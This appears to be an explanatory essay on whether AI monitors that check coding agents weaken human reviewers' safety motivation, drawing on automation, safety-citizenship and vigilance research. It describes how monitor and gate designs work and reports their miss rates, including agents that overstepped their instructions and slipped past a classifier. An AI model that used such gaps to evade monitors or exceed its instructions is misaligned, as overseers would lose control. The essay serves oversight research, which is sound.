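# Whether AI safety monitors weaken the safety motivation of the people who work beside them

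## AI monitors beside human reviewers and the argument that they erode motivation

An AI monitor is an AI system that checks the outputs or actions of another AI system and flags, rates or blocks them. Often a human reviewer also has the job of checking the same work. The clearest examples come from software engineering, where an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks on its own, writes a code change or asks to run a command, and both an AI monitor and an engineer review it.

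An AI monitor and a human reviewer together can catch faults that either would miss alone. But an engineer who knows that a monitor has already checked the work might read it less closely, or come to see its safety as someone else's responsibility. If this goes far enough, it could weaken the engineer's safety motivation, which is their willingness to put effort into safety because they value it.

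### Why people alone no longer keep up

AI monitors are part of scalable oversight, a line of research on using AI to help people supervise AI work that is too plentiful or too hard to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) defines each of these two problems. Amodei and colleagues (2016) asked how a limited amount of oversight could still steer the training of AI models when human time is short. Bowman and colleagues (2022) addressed the shortage of human ability that arises because the AI may outperform its supervisors at most of the skills the task needs.

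In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind discuss people's ability to judge AI output. They want oversight, which they call "amplified oversight", to produce a verdict as good as that of a person who understood every reason behind the output and could reflect on it without limit. They illustrate the difficulty with a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. To help the human judge, they propose having two copies of a model each try to point out flaws in the other's output, in the hope that one copy will expose a subtle flaw the judge would have missed.

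The shortage of time is easier to see. In code review, a colleague reads each change before it joins the main program. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that this used to work because reading code was faster than writing it, so an experienced engineer could get through a junior colleague's changes as fast as they arrived. Coding agents now write code faster than people can review it. At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, changes to one large shared store of code rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The faults may also be harder to see. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports that AI-generated changes contain 1.7 times the usual number of issues, hidden under a polished surface.

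When reviewers fall behind, teams can wait for them or merge changes without review. Osmani quotes industry figures that show both happening, with the median review taking 441.5% longer and 31.3% more changes merged with no review. Osmani notes that the figures come from companies that sell into this market, so the exact numbers don't deserve much trust, but it is hard to doubt that both have increased.

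### Four arrangements

Companies that bring in an AI monitor differ in how much of the work they still put in front of a person.

The mildest arrangement is an AI critic that comments before the person decides. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes one built for users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When an engineer opens a proposed change, several AI agents search it for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. About twenty minutes later, a summary comment appears on the change, with notes on particular lines. A person reads the comments and approves or refuses the change; the critic cannot approve anything. At Anthropic, the share of changes that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the critic's findings as incorrect. People may trust the critic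 more than they should because of the second figure, which covers only the bugs it reported and not the ones it missed.

An AI rater also decides which items need a person. A cheap model scores every item, the clear cases are accepted on that score alone, and the uncertain ones get a more careful check. Shah and colleagues call this hierarchical supervision, and in their version the more careful check may come from a stronger AI or from a human judge with AI help. The Claude Code team does something similar, but its classifier sorts changes by risk rather than by uncertainty. Each change needs approval from no person, one person or two, and some parts of the code always need a person. Wang says openly that the team wants most changes to need the attention of no more than one person, possibly the author, as long as reversals and incidents do not rise. From June to September 2026 the number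 of merged changes more than doubled while the share that the team had to reverse fell by over 40%, though that share includes only changes whose faults somebody noticed.

In the third arrangement, the AI monitor filters what people see. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) describes such a monitor, which OpenAI uses for the coding agents its own staff run. After an agent finishes its session, a model checks the record, including the agent's tool use and internal reasoning, for conduct at odds with the user's intent or the company's security rules. Suspicious cases go to a human reviewer, who therefore sees only what the monitor flags, and only after the work is done.

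The last arrangement takes the person out of ordinary decisions altogether. Claude Code used to ask its user before running commands or modifying files. In "auto mode" an AI monitor answers instead, by steps that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, and so do edits inside the user's own project.
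2. Everything else meets a fast classifier that gives a bare yes or no and leans toward blocking.
3. If the fast classifier objects, a slower pass reasons through the case and either confirms the block or lifts it.
4. A blocked agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the decision returns to the person.

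The agent may also ask the user directly after a single block, but a session can run for hours without a question. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

The AI systems people work beside today are mostly critics, sorters or gates, which are simpler than what the researchers have in mind. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known documented case of a leading AI company using the field's own scalable oversight protocols in production.

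### How common AI review is

The LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026, summarised in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026), surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in the finding about review capacity. Sonar, another vendor, reported similar levels of use in its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Of the 1,149 developers it surveyed, 55% had used AI for code review, though only 47% rated it very or extremely effective. Some teams rely on AI much more heavily. Claude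 writes and reviews about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, according to *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026).

In the LeadDev survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. So people commonly work beside AI tools, which is the situation where their motivation could erode. It is less clear how much the people contribute. Asked how well they understand the code they review, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Kerner also reports that if one AI agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it, 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable, and 14% the person who approved it.

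None of these numbers shows that AI review caused anyone to check less. Reviewers would hurry through larger and more frequent changes with or without a monitor, and 67% of respondents said changes have gotten larger.

### The erosion argument

The worry that AI monitors make people care less about safety can sound like a single claim. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Much safety work is voluntary and rests on motivation.
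2. An AI monitor lowers the reviewer's attention, effort or felt responsibility.
3. The loss reaches motivation itself, beyond the task that the monitor took over.
4. The loss outweighs what the monitor adds.

If all four hold, an organisation that adds a monitor ends up less safe than before. If any one fails, it doesn't follow.

Premise 1 matters because nobody can list in advance every odd thing a reviewer ought to report, so an organisation depends on people who report things unasked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes motivation among the human factors that oversight depends on, along with knowledge, skills and behaviour. It also warns of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. The filter and the gate both carry that risk, because a reviewer cannot stop something that never reaches them.

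Premise 2 is the easiest to believe, but the change it describes is nearly harmless on its own. A reviewer who stops looking for a kind of bug that the monitor reliably catches may have made a sensible decision about how to use their time, and the Claude Code team wants reviewers to do this. The argument depends more on premise 3, that the reviewer loses interest in hazards generally instead of moving the saved effort to another hazard. Premise 4 is a comparison, so even a real loss of motivation would not settle the matter if the monitor catches enough.

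People tend to infer the third premise too readily from the second because several different changes in a person can lead to the same bad approval. In an invented example, a reviewer named Ines checks the actions of a coding agent at a payments company. An AI monitor checks the same actions and has been right for months. Then the agent asks to delete a directory of old transaction logs containing records that the company must keep by law, and the monitor lets the request through.

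Perhaps Ines approves because her eyes slide over the line. Had she taken it in, she would have objected. She is attending less.

Or the reviewer does notice the directory and wonders what it is for. Finding out would take ten minutes, but she doesn't check because she assumes the monitor has dealt with it. She is still paying attention but making less effort.

Or she spends the ten minutes and asks a colleague, who gives her a wrong answer, and she approves. When the loss comes to light, she thinks whoever runs the monitor should answer for it. She checked as thoroughly as she would have a year ago, but she feels less responsible.

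If Ines cared less, it would show up in how she handles problems outside her job. That same week she notices that the agent's passwords give it far more access than its work requires. Passwords are not her responsibility. A year ago she would have written to the security team that evening, but now she doesn't report it.

The approval log looks identical in the first three versions and contains nothing about the fourth. The remedies also differ. A break might restore Ines's attention, and a rule that makes her the named owner of each approval might restore her sense of responsibility, but neither seems likely to get her to write the message about the passwords. Conversely, she could be half asleep at the approval screen and still write to the security team that night. The ample evidence that people pay less attention when they work beside machines therefore does not yet show that they care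 less.

### Whether overseeing degrades the overseer

The most forceful recent statement of the pessimistic view is the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI systems wears down the capacities a person needs to supervise them.

Mitchell and colleagues start with the user of an agent, who has to get their own work done while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for permission so often that people start approving without looking. They add a slower process, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least ready at the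 rare moment when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument with a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, so when tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards smooth summaries, and the next version of the agent is even easier to approve without checking.

Some critics expect people to adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Proponents of the argument reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan unfolds. Proponents also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because explanations can create misplaced trust and no interface eliminates fatigue. To those who expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, they reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training on the preferences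 of worn-out reviewers would make AI less aligned.

The argument is a good one about attention and skill, though the evidence for it is more mixed. Decades of research on automation support the general pattern, but for AI agents in particular the paper relies on self-reports and early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI's help. The paper covers motivation only briefly, in discussing the design of the overseer's role, where Mitchell and colleagues follow earlier work in requiring that the person want to do the job well and be in a position that rewards doing it well. This supports premise 2 but provides almost no support for premise 3.

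On this account, using and supervising agents degrades the overseer, and an AI monitor need not make that worse. The paper's remedies include automated checks for properties that need no judgement and "guardian agents" that watch for signs that a person's oversight is slipping, both of which are AI monitors or close to it. A monitor that spared Ines two hundred trivial prompts a day might leave her fresher for the one that matters.

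### The case that people were never a strong safeguard

The opposing view accepts much of this but holds that if people check badly, they had little motivation to lose. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that 62% of them had at some time bypassed the prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. These users withdrew while they still had prompts to answer, so a monitor's reassurance is unlikely to fully explain their behavior. Anthropic also reports that in a test with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, although the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

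Anthropic is defending its own product here, and a 97% approval rate is weaker evidence than it seems because, as the company concedes, most prompts concern safe commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. More tellingly, the same data show that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but the same population that approves almost all permission prompts evidently pushes back when it gets something worth judging. That looks more like boredom with a particular task than indifference.

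The strength of the opposing case also depends on whom the monitor replaces. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the full classifier let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic called this a large improvement for users who had switched off approval prompts, but "arguably" a step backward for those who approve each action with care. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. An organisation therefore benefits when the monitor replaces someone who approved actions out of habit, but may not if it leads a careful reviewer to start doing the same.

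All of this evidence bears on premise 4, and it comes from reviewers answering permission prompts, which is assigned, repetitive work. Ines's message about the passwords would not appear in a count of blocked commands. If much of what reviewers do for safety is like that message, their poor performance at the prompt is weak evidence of how much an organisation stands to lose when they stop caring.

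## Safety motivation and voluntary safety work

Premise 1 says that safety depends to a meaningful degree on voluntary acts, and that people do them because they are motivated to. The message Ines never wrote about the agent's passwords would have been such an act. Nobody had assigned it to her, and nobody would have blamed her for leaving it out, but it might have prevented something worse than the loss of some transaction logs. Psychologists have studied both claims in factories, hospitals and other risky workplaces, mostly with questionnaires. Their results support the premise, but in a weaker form than would best support the erosion argument.

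### Required and voluntary safety work

Safety compliance means doing what the rules require. An operator at a chemical plant complies by cutting the power to a pump before opening it. A reviewer on an AI team complies by reading every line of a change to the payments code, if the team requires it.

Safety participation consists of voluntary acts that do little for a person's own safety but make the workplace safer, such as going to an optional safety meeting at a plant or attending another software team's review of an incident it caused.

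Safety citizenship is nearly the same idea, but it comes from research on "organisational citizenship", the work people do for an employer beyond what the job formally requires. David Hofmann, Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Gerras applied the idea to safety in 2003 and divided it into six kinds of behaviour. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | At a chemical plant | On a team that reviews AI agents |
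|---|---|---|
| Helping | Showing a new operator how to purge a line | Showing a new reviewer how to read an agent's log |
| Stewardship | Pulling a colleague back from a leaking valve | Pausing an agent that is about to damage another team's data |
| Whistleblowing | Reporting a crew that skips its gas checks | Reporting a team that has switched its monitor off |
| Civic virtue | Keeping up with changes to the safety rules | Keeping up with what the monitor does and does not check |
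| Voice | Raising a worry about the schedule for a shutdown | Telling the security team that an agent has too much access |
| Initiating change | Proposing a safer way to load a tanker | Proposing a new rule after a near miss |

*Safety citizenship behavior (SCB) in the workplace* (Curcuruto, Conchie and Griffin, 2019) surveyed 1,065 workers about all six behaviours at a British construction company, an Italian chemical plant, a Russian tobacco factory and a Swiss pharmaceutical plant. In each country the answers fell into the same two clusters. Helping, stewardship, whistleblowing and civic virtue formed an "affiliative" cluster of behaviours that protect colleagues and keep existing arrangements working. Voice and initiating change were grouped as "challenging" because they try to alter those arrangements. Ines's message would have counted as voice. *Speaking up to prevent harm* (Noort,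 Reader and Gillespie, 2019) defines safety voice as speaking up about safety to prevent accidents and physical harm, which is a little narrow for software, where the harm is often to data or money.

Workplaces differ in which safety work is required and which is voluntary. In *Proactivity Toward Workplace Safety Improvement*, Curcuruto, Parker and Griffin (2019) studied an Italian petrochemical company where the law required team leaders to report hazards, but analysing near misses was voluntary. Employees also differ in which safety tasks they consider part of their job. Hofmann and his co-authors found that employees on good terms with their leader included more of these tasks, but only in groups that took safety seriously. Those who included more tasks also did more of them.

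An organisation worried about losing voluntary work could therefore make some of it a duty. Ines's employer, for example, could require staff to report any agent with more access than it needs. But a rule covers only what somebody thought of beforehand. Curcuruto, Parker and Griffin argue for studying initiative separately mainly because compliance deals with risks an organisation already knows about, while initiative deals with those nobody has yet described. An AI monitor can generalise much further than a written rule, but it still checks only the outputs or actions it was set up to check. In Ines's case, the monitor judged the agent's actions one at a time, and no single action revealed that the agent had too much access.

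If that is right, a monitor makes voluntary work more important, because a larger share of the remaining danger comes from things that are not on the checklist. Even a modest loss of that work would then be a reason to worry.

It is less clear how much voluntary work improves safety overall. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, provides the broadest evidence. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, participation (voluntary safety work) had a correlation of −.15 with accidents and injuries, and compliance (rule-following) had one of −.14. Both correlations are weak, as one would expect when accidents are rare and depend a good deal on luck. But they are almost the same, so in these data voluntary safety work is about as closely related to accidents as rule-following is.

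Voluntary safety work was also scarce long before AI monitors. A researcher interviewed in Safety+Health's *On Research* (2023) says several studies have found that more than half of employees don't speak up when they see something unsafe. In a typical workplace, many concerns would therefore already go unreported before a monitor was installed. The monitor would have less voluntary reporting to erode than the word "erosion" suggests, though the reports people do make may matter all the more.

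### How closely motivation tracks safety behaviour

Christian and colleagues gathered 90 studies of how safety motivation and other factors relate to safety at work. They corrected the correlations for the imprecision of the questionnaires, and this correction generally makes correlations somewhat stronger.

Safety motivation correlated at .57 with overall safety performance, a measure that combines required and voluntary behaviour. That is strong by the usual conventions, but it is based on only five samples totalling 1,393 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from .36 to .78. The correlation with compliance alone was .44. There were too few studies to calculate a correlation with participation, which is what premise 1 is about.

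Christian and colleagues expected motivation to matter more for voluntary safety work than for required work, and some indirect evidence supports this. Several factors that plausibly contribute to motivation correlated more strongly with participation (voluntary work) than with compliance (required work). Safety climate, employees' sense that the organisation takes safety seriously, correlated at .59 with participation and .48 with compliance. For leadership, the correlations were .35 and .24. The gap was widest for locus of control, the belief that one's own actions decide what happens, at .43 and .25. The confidence intervals overlap in every case, so no single comparison is strong evidence. The locus of control result is still relevant here because some oversight arrangements take decisions away from people.

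The meta-analysis also tested a model of how motivation might work. A little under half of motivation's total estimated effect on safety performance (.52) came through knowledge, as motivated people learned more about safety and behaved more safely as a result. A reviewer who stopped caring might therefore leave problems unreported at first and later stop recognising them. That loss of knowledge would take time to appear, so a short trial of an AI monitor would miss it.

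All of this assumes that motivation causes the behaviour, but most of the studies can't show that. Only 12 of the 90 followed people over time. In a typical study, people answered a single questionnaire about how much they cared about safety and how safely they behaved. If people who care more also report more hazards, caring may lead to reporting, but reporting may also lead people to care more, as when somebody raises a problem, sees it fixed and takes more interest from then on. A good manager could also produce both. Or some people may overrate themselves on both questions because they like to think well of themselves.

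Christian and colleagues checked whether self-reports inflate the correlations by comparing self-reports with official records and outside observers. They found no sign of inflation, but the check was weak. They had thirty self-report results and only one result from any other source for the relation between individual workers' view of the safety climate and their behaviour.

### Studies that followed people over time

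A 2006 study by the psychologists Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin provides stronger evidence. They surveyed staff at an Australian hospital twice and compared the answers with five years of accident records. Staff with higher safety motivation in the first survey later reported larger improvements in their safety behaviour. Work groups whose behaviour improved went on to have fewer accidents. The study supports premise 1 because it measured motivation before the improvements, although staff rated their own behaviour and the researchers did not test the effect of changing their motivation.

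The same study found that a work group's safety climate predicted later changes in its members' safety motivation. Motivation evidently changes with a person's surroundings, which for a reviewer include the AI monitor. This matters for the rest of the erosion argument because a monitor could hardly wear down motivation if it were a fixed trait, like conscientiousness.

The three studies in *Proactivity Toward Workplace Safety Improvement* add to the evidence, but their findings are easy to overstate.

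The first followed 86 team leaders at the Italian petrochemical company. They reported how often they had tried to make the work safer on their own initiative, helped others with safety and followed the rules. Six months later the company's safety office supplied its own records. Leaders who had reported more initiative made more suggestions and analysed more near misses (a standardised coefficient of .49, meaning that a leader one standard deviation higher in reported initiative tended to be about half a standard deviation higher in this recorded activity). Leaders who had reported more compliance filed more of the hazard reports that the law required (.42). Reported helping predicted neither. The study did not measure motivation, but it shows that people who say they take initiative really do, which is reassuring about the self-reports elsewhere in this literature.

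The second study did measure motivation, in 295 team safety supervisors from several companies, but only to test a new questionnaire. The questionnaire distinguishes between the belief that one can improve safety ("can do"), a personal reason to try ("reason to"), and the habit of thinking ahead about hazards. The study provides no evidence about what people do once they are motivated.

In the third study, 186 workers at a petrochemical plant answered questions about their motivation and behaviour, then answered the behaviour questions again 18 months later. After adjusting for initial behaviour, each of the three elements of motivation predicted later initiative, with coefficients of .20, .18 and .17. These are much smaller than the .57 in the meta-analysis, partly because adjusting for earlier behaviour makes the test stricter. The smaller figures are probably a better starting point for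 estimating how much initiative an organisation would lose if motivation fell. But Curcuruto and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions, since taking initiative might also raise motivation.

None of the three elements correlated significantly with later compliance, but emotional attachment to the organisation and personal scrupulousness did predict it. So reviewers could lose much of this kind of motivation and still follow every rule.

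### Loyalty to the company and ownership of safety

Curcuruto and Griffin (2018), in *Prosocial and proactive "safety citizenship behaviour" (SCB)*, compared two motivations that might lead someone to speak up. Affective commitment is an emotional attachment to the organisation. Psychological ownership is the feeling that a thing is one's own, which in this case meant feeling that the plant's safety programmes were a personal concern and could not be left to the supervisor, the union or the safety manager.

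They surveyed 314 workers at four chemical plants in southern Europe, about three quarters of the workforce. The workers reported how often in the past four months they had protected colleagues from danger (stewardship) and how often they had pushed for safety improvements (voice). Commitment predicted stewardship, with a coefficient of about .3, and ownership predicted voice, with a coefficient of .28. The simple correlations show how separate the two routes are:

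| | Stewardship | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Affective commitment | .39 | .22 |
| Psychological ownership | .13 | .35 |

Someone can be devoted to the company, look after everybody on the shift and still not raise problems. In a 2013 study described by Curcuruto, Conchie and Griffin, Stacey Conchie similarly found that intrinsic motivation (interest in safety for its own sake) drove challenging behaviour but not affiliative behaviour.

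Speaking up about safety is likely to depend on a person's own motivation, because rules and rewards push people to comply but do little to make them volunteer. A person who proposes a change has nobody else to blame if it goes badly. Colleagues may resist it, and the boss may have a deadline. Even if the change works, people get little thanks for preventing an accident.

In the survey, workers who thought the company supported their participation in safety spoke up barely more than others did (a correlation of .08, too small to distinguish from zero). The same was true of workers with safety-minded supervisors (.03). Curcuruto and Griffin interpret this to mean that encouragement helps only if it leads people to feel ownership of safety. A less hopeful interpretation is that encouragement has very little effect on whether people speak up. Their one-time survey can't show which interpretation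 is right.

Ownership also explains only a small part of why some workers speak up more than others. The model explained 8% of the differences in voice and 10% of those in stewardship. As a rough estimate, if the whole relation were causal and an AI monitor lowered reviewers' sense of ownership by a full standard deviation, which would be a large drop, voice would fall by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4. These assumptions favour the pessimistic view. The chemical workers averaged 3.1 on this scale, so the loss would be real but would still leave reviewers far from indifferent.

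AI monitors seem less likely to weaken safety motivation by reducing loyalty, since a tool that checks code gives an engineer no obvious reason to feel less attached to the company. They might still do so indirectly. Tear's *Understanding safety culture and safety citizenship through the lens of social identity* analysed a survey of 1,427 air traffic workers. It found that safety culture was linked to safety citizenship partly through how strongly workers identified with the organisation, and partly through how strongly they thought their colleagues did. People seem to influence one another in this respect. If an AI monitor replaces the second human reviewer on each change, Ines sees one fewer colleague making an effort over safety. We can only guess whether that would matter much, but adding the monitor while keeping the human reviewer would avoid it.

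### What each arrangement does to ownership

In the standard account of psychological ownership, the management scholars Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks (2001) argue that people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it closely and putting effort into it. A gardener who chooses the plants, knows the soil and does the digging will feel that the garden is partly hers even if somebody else legally owns it.

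This lets us compare the four ways companies now use AI monitors. The comparison is a theoretical prediction that the studies above did not test.

When an AI critic comments before Ines decides, she has as much control as before, because she still approves or refuses the change. She may learn the code better than she would have alone if she studies the change before opening the critic's comments, but if she starts with the comments, she may learn only the lines they mention. Starting with the comments also takes less effort, so she is likely to do that on a busy day.

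When a rater sorts changes by risk, the reviewer no longer handles the easy ones. She keeps full control of the difficult ones and can give each of them more time, which should strengthen her sense of owning them. But she loses familiarity with ordinary changes, which teach a reviewer what normal looks like. The theory predicts that she would feel stronger ownership over a narrower range of changes.

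When a monitor filters finished sessions and passes on only the suspicious ones, the reviewer can investigate and clean up but can no longer prevent anything in that session. The investigation may take a lot of effort, and people who do such work could well come to feel strongly about it. But their ownership extends only to the incident. They hardly see the agent's day-to-day running, where problems like the excessive passwords occur.

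The gate, as in Claude Code's auto mode, removes the most from the person's role. During an ordinary session the user doesn't make the decisions, see the actions in any detail or check them. The user therefore loses all three sources of ownership, at least for individual actions.

The effect of a gate on ownership, though, depends on how much ownership the person felt before. Users who approved nearly every permission prompt had formal control, but they learned little from the prompts and put almost no effort into each one. Routine approval doesn't make people feel that they own a process, so a gate that replaces such prompts probably destroys very little ownership. The LeadDev survey suggests something similar for code review. Many reviewers had already lost close knowledge of the code, and the volume of code and the fact that an AI wrote it are likelier causes than monitoring.

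A gate also creates new work for someone to own. Somebody has to write its rules, study its mistakes and decide what it should block. That person has plenty of control and knowledge, puts in plenty of effort, and might care about safety more than any reviewer did before. If a company gives this work to a small central group, that group feels more ownership and everybody else feels less, including the engineers who are closest to the agents and best placed to notice something odd. If the engineers who use a monitor can also adjust it, more of them may keep that feeling. This seems to be the theory's most useful practical consequence, though nobody should rely on it until someone has tried it.

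### Motivation crowding-out

People feel less ownership of something when they are less involved in it. Voluntary effort can also decline through what economists call motivation crowding-out, in which outside control or payment displaces people's existing willingness.

The best-known case comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). At ten day-care centres in Haifa, some parents regularly collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. In the fifth week of a twenty-week study, six of the centres began charging a small fine for lateness. Late pickups rose and settled at about twice their earlier level. The likely explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher and now felt they were buying a service. When the centres dropped the fine near the end of the study, the parents kept coming late.

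That last detail should worry anyone who plans to try an AI monitor and remove it if reviewers slacken. Once people see an obligation differently, removing what changed their view may not restore the old one. But this was a single study with six fined centres, and the fine was small. A large fine would presumably have made most parents arrive on time, even if it also changed how they felt about the obligation.

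Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied control without payment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their laboratory game, one player (the agent) received 120 points and decided how many to give to another (the principal), who received two points for each one given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice open or set a minimum. When the minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if the principal left the choice open and about 12 if the principal imposed the minimum. Control stopped agents from giving fewer than 5 points, but it roughly halved the average amount they gave. With a minimum of 20 points, these two effects roughly cancelled out.

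Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner later repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants, and reported the results in 2012. They again found that control weakened motivation, but the effect was smaller and usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control. Crowding-out seems to be real but to vary a good deal with the people and the setting, with the famous examples among the stronger cases.

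These experiments also leave part of the erosion argument untested. Both measured only the behaviour that was fined or controlled, which was lateness in one and giving up points in the other. Premise 3 is about a loss that spreads to other behaviour. A field experiment by Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder, *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2016), comes closer to testing that. They hired students to identify euro coins and monitored some of them for mistakes. The monitored students became less punctual, although the monitoring had nothing to do with punctuality. They did not steal more coins than before, so the effect did not spread to theft. Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating against their employer for the distrust.

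This is about the best support that crowding-out research offers for premise 3. Its relevance depends on whether reviewers feel about an AI monitor the way those students felt about having their own work checked.

### A fine, a distrustful boss or a tool

An AI monitor has little in common with a fine, because it doesn't charge Ines for a careless approval and so gives her no price to pay in place of an obligation. But it could similarly change what the situation means to her. The parents stopped thinking of lateness as a favour from a teacher. A reviewer might likewise stop thinking of her check as the thing that protects customers and start to see it as a formality that follows the real check. A company could bring this about through its language, for instance by describing human review as a bottleneck. This would be a change in how responsible she feels, however, and the fine experiment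 offers only an analogy for it.

The comparison with a distrustful boss has a more basic flaw, which is that the monitor restricts the AI coding agent rather than Ines. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, the principal restricted the agent, and the agent resented it. Ines and the monitor both check the AI's work, so if the monitor's presence expresses distrust, it is distrust of an AI whose work she also doubts. Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters set the minimum, so that it no longer reflected a decision by the principal. Agents did not hold back in the same way, because it was their own principal's distrust that had put them off. A company that switches on a monitor for every coding agent and every team isn't expressing distrust of any one reviewer.

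That changes if the company turns the monitor on the reviewers. The same system that checks an agent's actions can easily record how long Ines spent on each approval, how often she disagreed with the monitor and how often she turned out to be wrong. For her, this is employee monitoring, and the experiments on control then apply to her directly. A company may have good reasons to keep such records, since it can't otherwise tell whether its human reviewers are effective. But keeping them would create a risk to motivation that monitoring the agent alone does not, and if reviewers later grew sullen and stopped reporting problems, it would be a mistake to attribute that to the AI's checks on the code.

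For most reviewers, then, a monitor is most like the software that programmers have long used to check their code for common errors, and it would be odd to feel insulted by such a tool. Crowding-out therefore gives little reason to expect a monitor to make people care less about safety. Loss of ownership is a more plausible cause, because it can happen without anyone feeling insulted. A reviewer can like and trust a monitor and still find after a year that she no longer knows the system well enough to feel that its problems are hers.

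The studies of safety citizenship described here compared workers with one another, or followed them during ordinary work, in workplaces such as chemical plants and hospitals. They did not do the direct test, which would be to count what people reported unasked before and after an AI monitor was introduced. They support premise 1 reasonably well, since they show that voluntary safety work matters and that motivation is one of several things behind it. For premise 3, they provide a mechanism and a rough upper limit on its size, but no case in which a monitor triggered it.

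## Vigilance and automation complacency

Ines might approve the deletion of the transaction logs simply because her attention lapses. Premise 2 has more research behind it on vigilance and automation complacency than in any other area. Most of that research is much older than AI agents, and much of it concerns people who had strong reasons to care.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the faint blips of German submarines. The observers had trained hard and knew the danger of missing a submarine, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

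Mackworth built a test in which a clock hand moved round a blank face in small regular steps and occasionally took a double step. Observers watched it for up to two hours and reported the double steps. They caught roughly 85% in the first half hour. Accuracy then dropped by about 10%, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council, and kept falling slowly after that. In later studies, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, where vigilance means sustained attention to rare signals.

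Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline in vigilance. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If the observers had been missing signals because they didn't care enough, the urging should have helped at least a little.

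It is less clear what exactly declines. Signal detection theory, which psychologists brought into this research in the early 1960s, separates two reasons for missing a signal. Suppose each item gives the observer an impression of how suspicious it is. For harmless items these impressions scatter around 0, and for faulty items around a higher value, d′, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The observer objects whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, c. Then:

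- catch rate (the share of faulty items stopped) = Φ(d′ − c)
- false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items stopped) = Φ(−c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If d′ falls, the observer has become worse at telling the two kinds of item apart. If c rises, the observer can still tell them apart but wants more evidence before objecting.

Many of the early studies found that only the threshold moved, while others found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop looking from time to time. This would reduce both correct detections and false alarms, and it is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two.

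*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes recent work that attributes much of the change in threshold to motivation and effort, so attention and motivation aren't completely separate even in the laboratory. But this is the motivation to keep watching a dull display, and a telephone call can restore it. A telephone call would presumably not help if Ines had stopped caring whether customers came to harm.

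### Why people miss rare faults

Reviewing AI agents is tedious, and the problems reviewers look for are rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people stopped searching sooner when they rarely found anything.

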